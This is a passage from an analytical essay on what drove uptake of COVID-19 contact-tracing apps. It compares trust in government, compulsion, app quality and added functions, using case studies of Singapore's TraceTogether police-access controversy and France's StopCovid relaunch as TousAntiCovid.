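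App quality and trust can work together, because a good app can give people evidence that the authority behind it is competent. Several of the features Kahnbach and colleagues recommended, such as showing how many people use the app, could also affect uptake through social norms or the network effect rather than through design itself. They suggested that engagement deserves as much attention as privacy and security, partly because developers can improve it quickly, while governments can do little to change how much people trust them. Their evidence makes engagement worth testing in an experiment, but it does not show that engagement matters more than trust, because their analysis did not include trust.

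A larger study suggests that a government label did not generally put people off. *Country- and app-level factors affecting the adoption and evaluation* (Wu, Ye and colleagues, 2022) covered 267 COVID-19 apps of all kinds from 68 countries and global organisations such as the World Health Organization. Government apps had about eight times as many installations as other apps, after adjustment for functions, release date and national characteristics. Governments could advertise their apps to everyone, though, so the difference does not show that people preferred government apps because they trusted them.

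### Why about 20 countries cannot settle the cause

About 20 countries is a small sample, and any pattern among them could have many explanations. Even a correlation of zero across 21 countries would be compatible with a true correlation between about −0.43 and 0.43. With a sample of that size, Sussman's result therefore rules out a very strong relationship but not a moderate one.

The effect found in surveys of individuals would also be hard to see in national figures. Reported use differed between people with high and low trust by 32 points in the Swiss survey by von Wyl and colleagues and by 5 points in the Japanese one. The share of people who trusted their government was 50 points higher in Switzerland than in Britain. If nothing else differed, Swiss uptake should have been higher than British uptake by about 16 points on the Swiss estimate and 2.5 points on the Japanese one. Uptake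 across the 21 apps had a standard deviation of 12.5 points, so other national differences could easily hide an effect of either size.

Those other differences can even reverse the pattern. In a hypothetical country where 80% of people trust the government, 20% of them install its dull app, compared with 10% of the rest, so uptake is 18%. In a second country, only 40% trust the government, but the app is better, and 50% of trusting people install it, compared with 25% of the rest, so uptake is 35%. Trusting people are twice as likely to install the app in both countries, yet uptake is higher in the less trusting one.

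Surveys within a single country avoid this problem. *Why can governments use regulation but not technology?* (Jankovic, 2020) summarises research by Peter Loewen and colleagues on 1,060 Canadians and their country's app. Approval of the government's handling of the pandemic did not predict who had downloaded the app, but people who thought the government should use technology against the virus were more likely to have it. This supports Sussman more than the official account, though approval of a government's performance is not the same as trust. The researchers also adjusted for the belief that the government should use technology, which, like adjusting for perceived efficacy, may hide part of the effect of trust.

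#### Wealth, phones, launch dates and infections

Richer countries tend to have more trusted governments, although Belgium is a rich country with little trust in government, according to the Partnership for Public Service. People in richer countries may also have newer phones and better health services, which could each increase uptake even if trust had no effect. Phone access varies even within western Europe. Less than 80% of people in Portugal and Belgium had mobile internet in 2020, according to Frontier Economics' *Covid-19*. Portuguese uptake was still higher than Dutch uptake, so phone access alone does not explain the ranking.

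Launch dates seem to matter less than one might expect. In 24 countries that Loewen and colleagues compared in November 2020, the share of people who had downloaded an app was not related to how long it had been available. Only three countries had passed 40%. Although people had more time to join apps that launched early, developers had longer to fix faults in apps that launched later, and those launches coincided with the second wave of infections.

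Across the 21 apps, higher uptake went with fewer infections after launch, with a correlation of −0.61, stronger than any of the correlations with quality. The apps may have prevented some infections, but Kahnbach and colleagues thought other factors probably played a considerable role. A population that generally follows health advice could have high uptake and few infections, and might trust its government more because the outbreak is under control. Rising infections can also frighten people into downloading an app, which would push the correlation in the opposite direction.

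#### Downloads are not users

The review counted downloads because they were the only measure available for most countries. Switzerland had about two active users for every three downloads in the autumn of 2020. If this proportion varies between countries, a ranking by active use could differ from the one in the table. If distrustful people are the most likely to switch an app off, counting downloads would also understate the effect of trust.

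The choice of denominator and date also changes the figures. In England and Wales, 49% of eligible people with a compatible phone downloaded the app, compared with 36% of the population. A French article, *Positioning Digital Tracing Applications in the Management of the COVID-19 Pandemic*, gave uptake of 45% in Finland, 24% in Ireland, 21% in Switzerland, 19% in Germany and 13% in Italy. These five countries rank in the same order as in the review, but the Irish figure is about half the review's. France had reached 2.3% before it replaced its first app in October 2020. Using that figure would put France last in the eight-country example and reduce the correlation from 0.62 to 0.55.

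#### Trust moved while the apps were spreading

Gallup collected most of the 2020 trust data during the first wave, when people often rally behind their leaders. The OECD says the fieldwork for its comparison of Scandinavia with other members took place between 24 March and 4 May. Most of the apps did not exist yet, so they cannot have created the trust. But people decided whether to install them months later, when their trust in government could have changed.

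Trust in government fell in 18 of 22 OECD countries between April or May and June or July 2020, and the average dropped from 5.23 to 4.77 on a ten-point scale. In about the same period, it fell by 1.5 points in Malta and rose by 0.5 in Spain. A country's rank in April might therefore be a poor guide to its rank in November.

The largest changes the OECD reported, a rise of 35 percentage points in Iceland and a fall of 31 in Belgium, appear to run from 2007 to 2020 rather than within 2020. A 31-point fall in a single year is very unlikely, because about 60% of Belgians would have had to trust their government in 2019, when the country already ranked 35th of 41. The longer-term changes still matter for the comparison, because a single year's figure doesn't distinguish trust lost in a recent political crisis from decades of distrust, and the two may affect people's willingness to install an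 app differently. Belgian trust collapsed after a bitter election in 2019 and more than a year of talks to form a government, and Polish trust fell from over 50% in 2017 to 27.3% in 2020.

Each trust figure also has a sampling margin of error of around 3 points, based on about 1,000 interviews per country. Belgium and Poland are only 2.2 points apart, so their true order could be reversed, which would change the eight-country correlation to 0.57.

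Researchers cannot collect another round of this evidence. The remaining countries had left the EU system that linked national apps by February 2023, according to the European Commission's *COVID-19 contact tracing and warning apps*. The EU then retired the system. Better evidence comes from single countries where the government changed a rule, broke a promise or added a function to its app.

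## Singapore, where uptake rose after a promise on data was broken

In January 2021, Singapore's ministers admitted that the police could obtain data that they had said was only for contact tracing. This damaged trust in the contact-tracing system, while the system itself stayed the same. Hardly anyone left the programme in the following month, and about 390,000 people joined. But the government had already announced that people would soon need the system to enter malls, workplaces and restaurants, so it is hard to separate the effect of trust from the effect of this requirement.

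### From a voluntary app to an announced entry rule

GovTech, the government's technology agency, launched the TraceTogether app on 20 March 2020. Smart Nation Singapore (2020), the state's digital programme, asked users to register a mobile number, consent to its use for contact tracing and keep Bluetooth on. Each phone encrypted its record of encounters and deleted entries after 25 days. Users uploaded the record to a government server when contact tracers needed it. A separate system, SafeEntry, logged the venues people visited. They checked in at the door, for example by scanning a QR code with a phone.

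Only about 20% of the population had adopted TraceTogether by May (Huang, Guo and colleagues, *Determinants of the acceptance and adoption of a digital contact tracing tool*, 2022). In a poll that month, 45% of respondents had heard of the app but not downloaded it, mainly because they did not want the government tracing their movements (RSIS, *Coronavirus*, 2020). In a June YouGov survey, 57% of Singaporeans said they would carry a tracing device, and 45% said they trusted the government with their private data (Lay, *TraceTogether wearable device survey*, 2020). Bannister-Tyrrell and colleagues also cite an early survey in which people with more confidence in the government were more likely to have downloaded the app. The evidence from Singapore while use was optional therefore fits the official claim about trust fairly well.

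On 14 September the government began giving residents a free token, a small Bluetooth device that does the same job as the app. On 20 October it announced that many public venues would accept only the app or token for check-in. Sim's report for the *South China Morning Post*, *Coronavirus*, gave the end of December as the starting date for this rule. Ministers also said that Phase 3, the next stage of reopening, would have to wait until uptake reached 70%.

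The uptake figures in the table come from official statements and press reports. The sources for 2020 are *TraceTogether tokens distributed to boost contact tracing efforts*, *TraceTogether and SafeEntry* (Singapore's Ministry of Health), Malay Mail (2020) and *TraceTogether hits 70% usage target among S'pore residents before Christmas* (Mothership, 2020). The sources for 2021 are *Clarification on the Usage of TraceTogether Data* (Balakrishnan, 2021), *Contact tracing process shortened with almost 90% of Singapore residents using TraceTogether* (Nation Thailand, 2021) and *TraceTogether Programme Data Deregistration* (Balakrishnan, 2021).

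| Date | Reported uptake | What happened around then |
|---|---|---|
| 14 September 2020 | About 40% (2.4 million downloads) | Token distribution began nationwide |
| 29 October 2020 | Almost 3 million people | Nine days after the entry rule was announced |
| 11 December 2020 | More than 60% | Phase 3 still depended on reaching 70% |
| 21 December 2020 | More than 70% | Government put off the entry rule until everyone could collect a token |
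| 5 January 2021 | 78% | Day after the police disclosure |
| 26 February 2021 | Close to 90% of eligible residents (4.7 million) | Parliament had limited police access |
| 30 April 2021 | About 92% of people over six (4,923,054) | Entry rule still not in force nationwide |

These figures are not perfectly comparable, because officials counted app downloads in October (2.7 million) but unique app users in December (2.05 million, alongside 1.75 million tokens). The denominator probably changed too. The April total is 92% of people over six but about 86% of the whole population of 5.7 million. Even so, uptake roughly doubled between mid-September and early January, before the public knew that police could access the data.

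Factors other than the announced rule may also have raised uptake. Tokens helped people who had no smartphone or found the app a nuisance, and MDDI's *TraceTogether Adoption Surpasses 70%*, a statement on the digital ministry's website, described demand for them as much higher than expected. According to Chen and Thio, the iPhone app had to stay open on the screen for Bluetooth to work. *Public Perception of the Use of Digital Contact-Tracing Tools* (Huang, Tay and colleagues, 2022), a survey at a large public hospital, found that only 8 of 34 older women were using TraceTogether in early July 2020. By mid-February 2021, 93 of 99 older adults were using it, a higher share than among younger adults. Privacy promises alone are unlikely to explain this reversal between age groups.

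The promise of a freer social life probably helped as well. In *The value of social interactions and incentives*, 3,839 people in Singapore chose between hypothetical packages that varied in how much socialising they allowed, whether a digital tool traced the user and whether there was an incentive. Respondents strongly preferred more socialising, and incentives had no clear overall effect. The 70% target gave even people who cared little about warnings a reason to want others to use the tool, because each new user brought reopening closer.

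### What the government had promised, and what it admitted

In June 2020 Vivian Balakrishnan, the minister in charge of the Smart Nation programme, told reporters that there was "no intention" to use the app or token to catch people breaking rules. Opposition MP Sylvia Lim (2021) later told Parliament that several ministers had given blanket assurances that the data was only for tracing COVID-19 contacts. CSIS's *Singapore's Updated TraceTogether Privacy Policy Could Erode Public Trust* cites a November 2020 survey in which 68% of respondents had quite high or very high confidence that the government would use the data only for contact tracing.

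On 4 January 2021 an MP asked whether the police could use TraceTogether data. Desmond Tan, a junior home affairs minister, replied that the Criminal Procedure Code let them obtain it, like any other data, for criminal investigations (Tan (2021), in *Oral Reply to Parliamentary Question on Whether TraceTogether Data will be Used*). They had already done so in a murder case. Keeping the records on people's phones did not prevent this, because the police could order a person to hand over the phone or token.

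Balakrishnan told Parliament the next day that he "had not thought of the CPC" when he gave his assurance. He also interpreted the 78% uptake as a sign that people trusted the government to protect their data. That inference was weak, because most of those people had joined while they still believed the earlier assurance and expected the entry rule. Gerald Giam, the opposition MP who had pressed Tan for details, warned that the disclosure could reduce uptake (Giam (2021), in *TraceTogether and police investigations*).

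The government acknowledged its error on 8 January and promised a law, in MDDI's *Upcoming Legislative Provisions For Usage Of Data From Digital Contact Tracing Solutions* (2021). The Jakarta Post's *Singapore limits contact-tracing data access after outcry* (2021) reported that Parliament passed the law on 2 February, limiting police access to investigations into seven categories of serious offence, including terrorism, rape and possession of firearms. The law took effect on 1 March, and the government began publishing half-yearly reports on police requests. When a United Nations expert called the affair "surveillance creep", Singapore's Ministry of Foreign Affairs objected in *Singapore's reply to the letter from Special Rapporteur* (2021) that the law had restricted an existing power and created no new one. This is a fair description of the law, but people had given up their data on the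 understanding that the power did not apply.

Within four weeks the government had broken a promise, apologised and put a narrower promise into law. The figures show the combined effect of all three, so it is harder to tell how the broken promise alone affected uptake.

### Who left and who joined

Only 350 people asked the government to delete their data in the month after the disclosure, while more than 390,000 joined, according to Mothership (2021). By 30 April, total requests had reached 1,155, or about one for every 4,300 participants.

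Later figures suggest that January 2021 was an ordinary month for deregistration requests. From January 2021 to April 2022 the government deregistered about 5,900 users, an average of 370 a month (Teo (2022), *Requests to deregister from TraceTogether programme*). People may have left in later months for other reasons, such as moving abroad, but a wave of protest in January should still have pushed that month's total well above the average, which did not happen.

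The number of new users is harder to interpret, because nobody knows how many would have joined if the police had never had access. Uptake rose from just over 70% to 78% in the 15 days before the disclosure, so roughly a quarter of the people still outside the programme joined. About a third of those who remained outside joined in the month after it, which means the weekly rate of joining among non-users fell by roughly a third. Distrust could explain that, but so could a shortage of tokens, or the keenest people having already joined. The disclosure may have slowed uptake, as Giam feared, without reversing it.

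Balakrishnan offered a more flattering explanation, that Singaporeans knew he had misspoken but still trusted the system to protect public health and the police to behave lawfully. Some people surely did. For *The Roles of Trust in Government and Sense of Community*, Kang, Lee and colleagues (2024) interviewed a 56-year-old teacher who thought only criminals had reason to worry and a 24-year-old who felt betrayed by the government. Both had used TraceTogether, so a count of participants does not show this difference in trust.

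### Staying registered without taking part

Anyone angry in January 2021 could have stopped using TraceTogether and still entered most venues for another four months. Most venues accepted a scan with the phone's camera, the national Singpass app or an identity card, although some higher-risk venues already required the TraceTogether app or token. That requirement became nationwide on 17 May, two weeks earlier than planned because infections were rising, according to MDDI's *TraceTogether-Only SafeEntry Brought Forward To 17 May 2021* (2021).

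But people expected to need it soon, which gave them a reason not to deregister. Migrant workers had also been required to take part since May 2020, and CSIS reported that people who had tested positive could not have their data deleted. The low number of requests is therefore weak evidence of trust.

Avoiding tracing was also easier than deregistering. An angry user could turn off Bluetooth or leave the token in a drawer and still count as a participant. Balakrishnan acknowledged in February 2021 that some people were "gaming" the system in this way and appealed to them to stop. Kang and colleagues interviewed 12 users, some of whom said they preferred the token because they could take it out only when they had to check in. One pointed out that if she left it at home, nobody could trace her.

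These examples show that some people took part only on paper, but not how many. The government's measures suggest that it was worried about this. It repeatedly reminded users to keep Bluetooth on and carry their tokens, and from June 2021 it required more venues to install devices that did not light up or beep if a visitor's token was not working. These checks could ensure that people had working tokens when they entered a restaurant, but not that they carried them elsewhere, such as to a friend's flat.

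Even moderate non-use would sharply reduce the system's coverage. Under random mixing, it would cover about 85% of encounters if everyone among the 92% ran it, but only about 48% if three in four of them did.

In April 2021 the government said that the system had helped contact tracers identify 75 people who needed to quarantine and would probably have been missed by manual tracing (MDDI's *TraceTogether-Only SafeEntry To Start From 1 June 2021* (2021)). It also said that TraceTogether and SafeEntry together had cut the average tracing time from four days to less than one and a half. So enough people were running TraceTogether for it to be useful, but neither figure shows whether active use fell after January.

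### What people told interviewers at the hospital

The hospital survey is the best evidence on attitudes over time, because interviewers questioned patients and visitors from July 2020 to February 2021. Huang, Guo and colleagues divided the 3,943 respondents into three groups by interview date.

| Period | Willing to use TraceTogether | Said they were using it |
|---|---|---|
| July–October 2020 | 68.2% | 38.4% |
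| November–December 2020 | 83.3% | 63.9% |
| January–February 2021 | 86.3% | 85.1% |

In the first period, the share of people willing to use TraceTogether was about 30 percentage points higher than the share using it. By the last period, the gap had almost closed. This suggests that much of the growth came from people who had no strong objection but had not got round to joining, rather than from committed opponents whom the rule forced to join. Willingness also rose after the disclosure, though people may have said they were willing because they expected to need the system anyway.

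People who were more concerned about their personal data were still less willing to use the app and less likely to use it. With other factors held constant, each step up on a scale of concern reduced the odds of willingness by 32% in the first period, 38% in the second and 47% in the third, and the odds of actual use by 31%, 27% and 26%. Concern seems to have had a growing effect on willingness but not on use, as one would expect if people were preparing for an entry rule. However, the margins of error overlap, so the trends could be due to chance. Concern about data is also only one part of trust in a government.

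In all three periods, people were more likely to use TraceTogether if they thought that many others used it or that those important to them would recommend it. Both beliefs would have become more common as uptake rose, which could have kept the number of users growing whatever people thought of the police.

Huang, Tay and colleagues analysed the concerns that respondents at the same hospital described. Software scored each word from −1 (very negative) to 1 (very positive) and added up the scores. Comments became more negative after the entry rule was announced, even as uptake rose, and were most negative in January 2021. The researchers concluded that some uptake was involuntary. Because interviewers had asked for concerns, mostly negative answers were inevitable, but the change over time is still informative.

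### The claim that trust mattered as much as technology

Officials and academics still cite Singapore as evidence that trust is important. Mitra, Sumona and colleagues (2026) wrote in *From Knowledge to Legitimacy*, a conceptual paper on AI in disease surveillance, that sustained participation in TraceTogether depended "as much upon institutional trust and perceived legitimacy as upon technological effectiveness". They collected no data of their own and cite only the study by Kang and colleagues for this claim.

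Kang's team surveyed people in January and February 2021, when 95% of the sample already had the app or token, and questioned 626 of those users again in August. They measured whether people intended to keep using TraceTogether if it became optional, not actual participation. Trust in the government in the first survey was associated with lower privacy concerns and a stronger belief in the system's benefits six months later.

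The estimates do not support equal importance either. A standardised effect is the change in an outcome, in standard deviations, associated with a one-standard-deviation change in its predictor. Perceived benefits had an effect of 0.53 on intentions, and privacy concerns only −0.07. Trust worked through both, with effects of 0.28 on perceived benefits and −0.39 on privacy concerns. Multiplying the effects along each path and adding the results gives a rough indirect effect of 0.18 for trust (0.28 × 0.53 plus 0.39 × 0.07). The same calculation gives about 0.29 for a sense of community with other users, which had an effect of 0.54 on perceived benefits.

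The comparison slightly favours perceived benefits over trust. People answered the questions about benefits and intentions in the same questionnaire, which tends to inflate the link between them, but had answered the trust questions months earlier. The simple correlation between trust and intentions was still substantial, at 0.44. Even a perfect comparison would not show how much the system's real effectiveness mattered, because perceived benefits are only beliefs about the system. Kang and colleagues also say they cannot establish the direction of cause, because they did not measure intentions in the first survey.

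The national figures are a harder test of the claim by Mitra and colleagues. If participation depended on trust as much as on technology, breaking a promise about data while the technology stayed the same should have reduced participation noticeably. Instead, participation rose from 78% to about 92% in four months. Trust in Singapore may have been strong enough to withstand the broken promise, and the new law may have restored some of it. The claim could also be true of active use, which the figures do not measure. For registration, though, Singapore is better evidence that an expected entry rule, free tokens and the prospect of reopening can outweigh a loss of trust.

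### Why compulsion worked in Qatar and China but not in India

Other governments went further than Singapore. Chen and Thio compiled approximate uptake figures for 15 countries between December 2020 and February 2021, along with each system's rules and where it stored data.

| Country | Rule | Where the data was held | Uptake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qatar | Mandate | Central server | 85–95% |
| China | Access condition | Unclear | 75–85% |
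| Singapore | Required at some venues and events | Phone or token; check-ins on a central server | 65–75% |
| New Zealand | Voluntary | Phone | 55–65% |
| Ireland, Norway | Voluntary | Phone | 45–55% |
| Iceland | Voluntary | Phone | 35–45% |
| Australia, Germany, Switzerland, United Kingdom | Voluntary | Phone | 25–35% |
| Uruguay | Voluntary | Phone | 15–25% |
| India | Mandate for many people | Central server | 15–25% |
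| France | Voluntary | Central server | 5–15% |
| South Africa | Voluntary | Phone | 0–10% |

Three of the four countries with some compulsion had the highest uptake. Countries that stored data on a central server had both the highest uptake in the table and some of the lowest. The link between compulsion and uptake is only suggestive, because it rests on four countries with very different political systems, but it fits the rise in Singapore.

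Qatar and China checked people's apps before letting them into public places or onto transport. Qataris had to show the Ehteraz app to use public transport or enter a supermarket, and the app demanded access to their photos. A security flaw put the personal information of more than a million users at risk. High uptake in Qatar doesn't show that the system was trustworthy, or that people thought it was. In China, guards at checkpoints scanned a personal QR code, which showed green for healthy, yellow for seven days at home or red for quarantine. The authorities published little about how they assigned the colours, and people who distrusted the process still needed a green code to get on a train.

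India's Aarogya Setu app was officially voluntary, but compulsory for people in containment zones and for government and private-sector employees. Only about 34% of the population had a smartphone, so uptake could not have exceeded about a third. Uptake of 15–25% of the population would be roughly 44–74% of smartphone owners. The voluntary app in England and Wales reached 49% on a similar measure, so the Indian rules may have raised uptake among smartphone owners a good deal or very little.

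Enforcement was also patchy. The government first required office workers to use the app, sometimes with police enforcement, then downgraded the requirement to "advisable" and let employers set their own rules. An economist writing in Route Fifty's *Digital contact tracing's mixed record abroad spells trouble for US efforts* also blamed fears of surveillance. The app collected both satellite location and Bluetooth data, and India had no data protection law. Prime Minister Narendra Modi was extremely popular at the time, but this did not remove those fears.

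Singapore avoided India's main problem even though far more of its people, about 88%, had smartphones. It gave a free token to anyone who wanted one and postponed the entry rule until everyone had had a chance to collect one.

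## France, where a new function changed uptake

France is a simpler case than Singapore, because trust in its government changed little while the app gained new uses. StopCovid, launched in June 2020, only traced contacts. In October the government relaunched it as TousAntiCovid ("all against COVID"), with news, local infection figures and soon the form people needed to leave home during lockdown. In 2021 it could also store the health pass, the proof of vaccination, recovery or a negative test required in restaurants and many other venues. Registrations rose from 4% of the population in October 2020 to 59% in January 2022, but far fewer people used the app to trace contacts.

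### The same operator and the same central server

The French health ministry and the state secretariat for digital affairs were responsible for the app throughout. The tracing protocol, ROBERT, also stayed the same, according to the Ministère des Solidarités et de la Santé's *Rapport d'activité TousAntiCovid* (2022). It matched encounters on a central server, and France had rejected the Google and Apple framework because it wanted control of the technology. Anyone who distrusted the French state with a central server in 2020 therefore had the same reason to do so in 2021.

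The comparison is still imperfect. The app had a new name and more publicity, including a text message campaign in November 2020. The new functions also required less trust than tracing did, because certificates stayed on the phone and people could use the wallet without registering on the server. A distrustful person could carry a health pass in the app without sharing any contacts.

### Uptake and trust over time

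The ministry counts a registration when someone first activates the app, which creates an anonymous account on the server. The total includes people who later deleted the app without deregistering, and some people twice because they reinstalled it. It leaves out people who used only the wallet and never registered.

The table uses the ministry's registration figures, plus figures for 1 December and 22 December 2020 from two government answers to the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament. The early November figure is from Le Quotidien du Médecin's *TousAntiCovid mieux que StopCovid*, and the September 2021 figure is from Naous, Bonner and colleagues (2022), *Learning From the Past to Improve the Future*. The last column shows the share of adults who trusted Prime Minister Jean Castex that month to pursue good policies, from Harris Interactive's *Baromètre de confiance politique*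 (2022), an online poll of about 1,000 people.

| Date | Registered users | Share of population | Trust in the prime minister |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 October 2020, last day of StopCovid | 2.8 million | 4% | 43% |
| Early November 2020 | 7.4 million | 11% | 43% |
| 1 December 2020 | 10.5 million | 16% | 41% |
| 22 December 2020 | 11.7 million | 17% | 41% |
| September 2021 | 32 million | 47% | 46% |
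| 30 November 2021 | 36.9 million | 55% | 47% |
| 1 January 2022 | 39.4 million | 59% | 44% |

Other published counts for StopCovid are lower, between 2.3% and 3% of the population. The comparison of 21 European apps gives 17.3% for France, based on 11.6 million downloads, a figure from after the relaunch and before the health pass. The French app would have ranked near the bottom of that table a few months earlier and near the top a year later.

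Trust in the government as a whole was similarly steady. CEVIPOF, a political research centre at Sciences Po in Paris, found that 27% of people trusted the government in February 2020, 32% in April 2020 and 35% in February 2021 (*Baromètre de la confiance politique*, 2021). The figure was still 35% in January 2022 (*Baromètre de la confiance politique*, 2022). Trust rose by 3 points between the weeks before StopCovid and the winter after the relaunch, while uptake grew from nothing to 17%. By January 2022 uptake had more than tripled, with no change in trust. Even if everyone in that 3-point rise had installed the app because they had come to trust the government, they would explain only a small part of the growth.

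In these polls, stable totals can hide gains in trust among some people and losses among others. Trust in the prime minister also rose by 6 points between June and November 2021, which is more than sampling error would normally produce. Neither poll asked about the app, and trust varied greatly between public bodies. *The Scale of Trust* (2022), a working paper on political trust in Europe, reports that 81% of people trusted hospitals in February 2021. France never tried an app run by a more trusted body, so its experience cannot show whether one would have done better. Low trust may also have held back StopCovid. Still, the polls show that uptake could rise by more than 50 points without a comparable rise in trust.

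### Why people ignored StopCovid

StopCovid offered its users little benefit. In its first weeks, 68 users reported a positive test and 14 people received a warning (Le Quotidien du Médecin's *StopCovid malgré une utilisation plus que modeste, le gouvernement défend l'application*). By October the totals were 7,969 reports and 472 warnings. With 4% uptake and random mixing, the app could cover about 4% of a user's encounters and less than 0.2% of all encounters in the population.

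*Health Care Students' Knowledge of and Attitudes, Beliefs, and Practices* reports a survey of 318 future doctors, pharmacists and nurses on a health sciences campus in Bordeaux. Student interviewers questioned them between 25 September and 16 October 2020, just before the relaunch. Only 36 had ever downloaded the app, and 15 were still using it.

Of the 210 who knew about the app but had not downloaded it, 42.9% saw no interest in it or need for it. Another 17.6% thought it could not work because too few people used it, and the same share had not had time to think about it. Only 15.7% mentioned data security or fear of being located. Respondents could give several reasons. Among the 21 students who had removed the app, 14 said it was not useful.

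Many students knew little about the app, and this also affected their answers about privacy. Half of the 318 students wrongly believed that StopCovid tracked their location. After hearing a short description, 38 of the 72 who had never heard of the app said they would download it, but this was only an intention, and the interviewers had just told them how the app protected their data. About a quarter of the informed non-users said they might change their minds if more people used it, a network effect that works against a new app.

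The students are not typical of France, and the questionnaire did not ask directly about trust in the government. An earlier survey of 1,849 French adults, which the Bordeaux researchers cite, found that trust in the government's handling of the crisis was strongly related to potential use of an app. Distrust probably put some people off, but for most of these students the more immediate problem was that StopCovid was of no use to them.

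### The relaunch, the lockdown and the second wave

StopCovid had averaged about 20,000 registrations a day, whereas TousAntiCovid gained 4 million between 22 October and 1 November 2020. Nearly 900,000 came on 1 November alone, soon after a second lockdown began. The ministry linked this peak to heavy use of the app's exit certificates. People had to carry a certificate to justify leaving home, and the app saved them from filling one in on paper.

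The certificates are unlikely to explain the whole surge. About 3.1 million people registered on the other ten days, and most of those days came before the lockdown. The relaunched app offered regular news and official infection figures for the user's area, and its launch received wide publicity. Infections were also rising quickly, which gave people a stronger reason to want warnings.

The second wave alone did not make StopCovid popular. Infections among people in their twenties in the region had already reached about 252 per 100,000 a week when the Bordeaux students answered their questionnaire. Growth also slowed as the exit certificates became less necessary. Registrations rose by 3.1 million in the four weeks to 1 December but by only 1.2 million in the next three weeks, and the certificates ended on 15 December. Some slowing was to be expected anyway once the keenest people had joined.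 Because the relaunch, the lockdown and the second wave came within about two weeks of each other, national totals cannot show how much each contributed.

### What the health pass added

The evidence from summer 2021 is clearer. The app added storage for test certificates in April and for vaccination certificates in May. On 9 June the government began requiring a health pass at events and venues for 1,000 people or more. Registrations rose by 1.4 million between 1 and 10 June, when infections were low, so fear of the virus is a poor explanation for the increase.

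On 12 July President Emmanuel Macron announced that the pass would apply more widely. Another 2.6 million registrations followed by 21 July, when the rule began to apply to venues for more than 50 people. On 9 August the government removed the minimum size. Trust in the prime minister was 41% in June and 43% in both July and August, a change within the poll's margin of error of about 3 points.

Users gave the same explanation when the polling company Kantar Public surveyed 54,466 of them in October 2021. Of these, 36% said they had downloaded the app mainly for the health pass and 24% mainly for Bluetooth tracing. The questionnaire appeared in the app, and the ministry acknowledged that it mostly reached regular users who viewed the app favourably. The survey therefore probably overstates interest in tracing.

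Unlike Singapore's entry rule, the French pass required a valid certificate, which people could carry on paper instead of in the app. The app was popular because it was a convenient way to meet a rule that people would have faced anyway. Vaccination was spreading at the same time, and travellers could also use the certificates, so some of the growth might have happened without the restaurant rule.

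Distrust may still have affected who used the app. *From contact tracing to COVID-19 pass holder* reports a survey of 2,022 adults, matched to the French population by gender, age, occupation and area. Of all respondents, 41% had never downloaded TousAntiCovid, compared with 85% of those who were unvaccinated. Many unvaccinated people had no vaccination certificate to store, which may fully explain the difference. But people who distrust the authorities may also be less willing to get vaccinated, in which case distrust indirectly kept them from using the app. Use also rose with income and education, so the new function did not remove the social differences in uptake.

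### Carrying the app and using its tracing

In the same survey, 55.5% of adults used the app, but only 23.3% used its Bluetooth tracing. The other 32.2% used it only to store their health pass, which does not trace contacts. If adults mixed at random, tracing by 23.3% of them would cover about 5% of their encounters with each other, compared with about 31% if everyone who used the app had turned tracing on.

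The number of people using contact tracing may have changed little after the relaunch. Adults make up nearly four-fifths of the French population, so 23.3% of adults is about 12 million people. The app had 11.7 million registrations in December 2020, though some of those users had probably joined only for the exit certificates. The wallet and the pass therefore account for most of the later growth in registrations but may have added only a few million people to contact tracing.

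Official statistics don't directly show whether people who opened the app also used contact tracing, because the ministry, for privacy reasons, kept no record of how often users turned Bluetooth on or off. It estimated that people had opened the app on 33.5 million devices in the month to 30 November 2021, up from about 15 million in June. (The ministry said it had assumed that 31% of iPhone users shared their data, but it used 36% in its calculation. Using 31% would give 35.7 million.) These figures include people who opened the app to show a pass at a café, whether or not tracing was on.

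The number of warnings per reported positive test is another check, because it should depend on how many of the infected user's contacts were running tracing. Between 28 November and 18 December 2020, an average of 414 users a day reported a positive test and 511 received a warning, or 1.2 warnings per report. In November 2021 there were 2,971 reports and 5,065 warnings a day, or 1.7 per report.

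Registrations had more than tripled in between. If the newcomers had used tracing as much as earlier users did, the ratio should have risen to about 4. It should have risen further because the earlier period included part of a lockdown and the ministry later widened its definition of a risky contact. The ministry gives the November 2021 ratio as 1.9 in one place and 2.5 in another, but even 2.5 is only about double the earlier figure. Phones that failed to detect each other could have lowered both ratios, so the gap is only an indication of low use.

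Some of the new users did take part in contact tracing. The ministry estimated that 38% of users who tested positive between October 2020 and November 2021 reported it in the app, and 35% in December 2021, after millions had joined for the pass. It also thought that tracing ran more reliably because people opened the app to show a pass. But between 10 September and 28 November 2021, only about 2% of users who reported an infection had received a warning from the app in the previous two weeks, compared with 17–24% for human contact tracing. The 2% figure was probably an underestimate, because many infected users never reported their tests and so never triggered warnings.

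The Direction générale de la santé's *Rapport d'activité TousAntiCovid* (2023) covers the period after the government lifted the pass requirement for most venues on 14 March 2022. The app had sent about one warning per reported case in the winter, but by mid-September it sent only one for every ten. The decline had begun in late December, and the rule that contacts had to isolate also ended in March, so the end of the pass is only one possible cause. By the time the government switched off tracing in January 2023, people had downloaded the app on 62.9 million devices, and it had warned more than 4.3 million people. About two-thirds of those warnings came in the two months from 22 December 2021, when Omicron infections peaked.

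### Added services in experiments and in other countries

Naous and colleagues studied added services in Germany using conjoint analysis, a market research method in which respondents compare hypothetical versions of a product that differ in several features at once. Researchers use their choices to estimate how much each feature matters. The team then simulated how many people would adopt different versions of a contact-tracing app. Respondents favoured the privacy protections that most European apps already had, but extra services with a clear benefit were also important for adoption. Different groups wanted different services.

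Naous and colleagues cite earlier choice experiments in Germany and the United Kingdom, which also found that benefits such as priority testing could increase uptake. These choices were all hypothetical, and what people say they would do often differs from what they do. France is a useful complement because people there actually installed the app, though the new functions were not assigned at random.

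Naous and colleagues attribute TousAntiCovid's success to its added features. Their comparison of countries suggests the effect depends on local conditions. Germany's app also gained a certificate wallet, and its users rose from 17.8 million in September 2020 to 32.4 million a year later. Italy's app gained one too but reached only about 10 million users, or 16% of the population. It had already been downloaded 9 million times by late 2020. Italians could also store the certificate in another government app, which may explain the difference.

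A certificate wallet also differs from most of the extras in these experiments because it is useful even if nobody else installs the app, whereas StopCovid needed many users before it could help any of them. The wallet was therefore a good way to increase registrations, but it did much less for tracing, which still depended on people choosing to switch Bluetooth on. Their doubts about doing so remained, and in a written question to the Assemblée nationale, a member of parliament described growing concern about the app's handling of personal data.

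## Germany, where payment worked better than persuasion

Researchers in Germany ran experiments on the national app, randomly choosing who saw a short video or was offered money. This allowed them to measure the effect of each, whereas national totals could not separate the effects of the changes in France because several came at once. The videos left people better informed but no more likely to use the app. Offers of a few euros raised uptake substantially, although in a separate experiment with students, most of the gain from payment had faded eight months later.

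### An app that most people could install and many did not want

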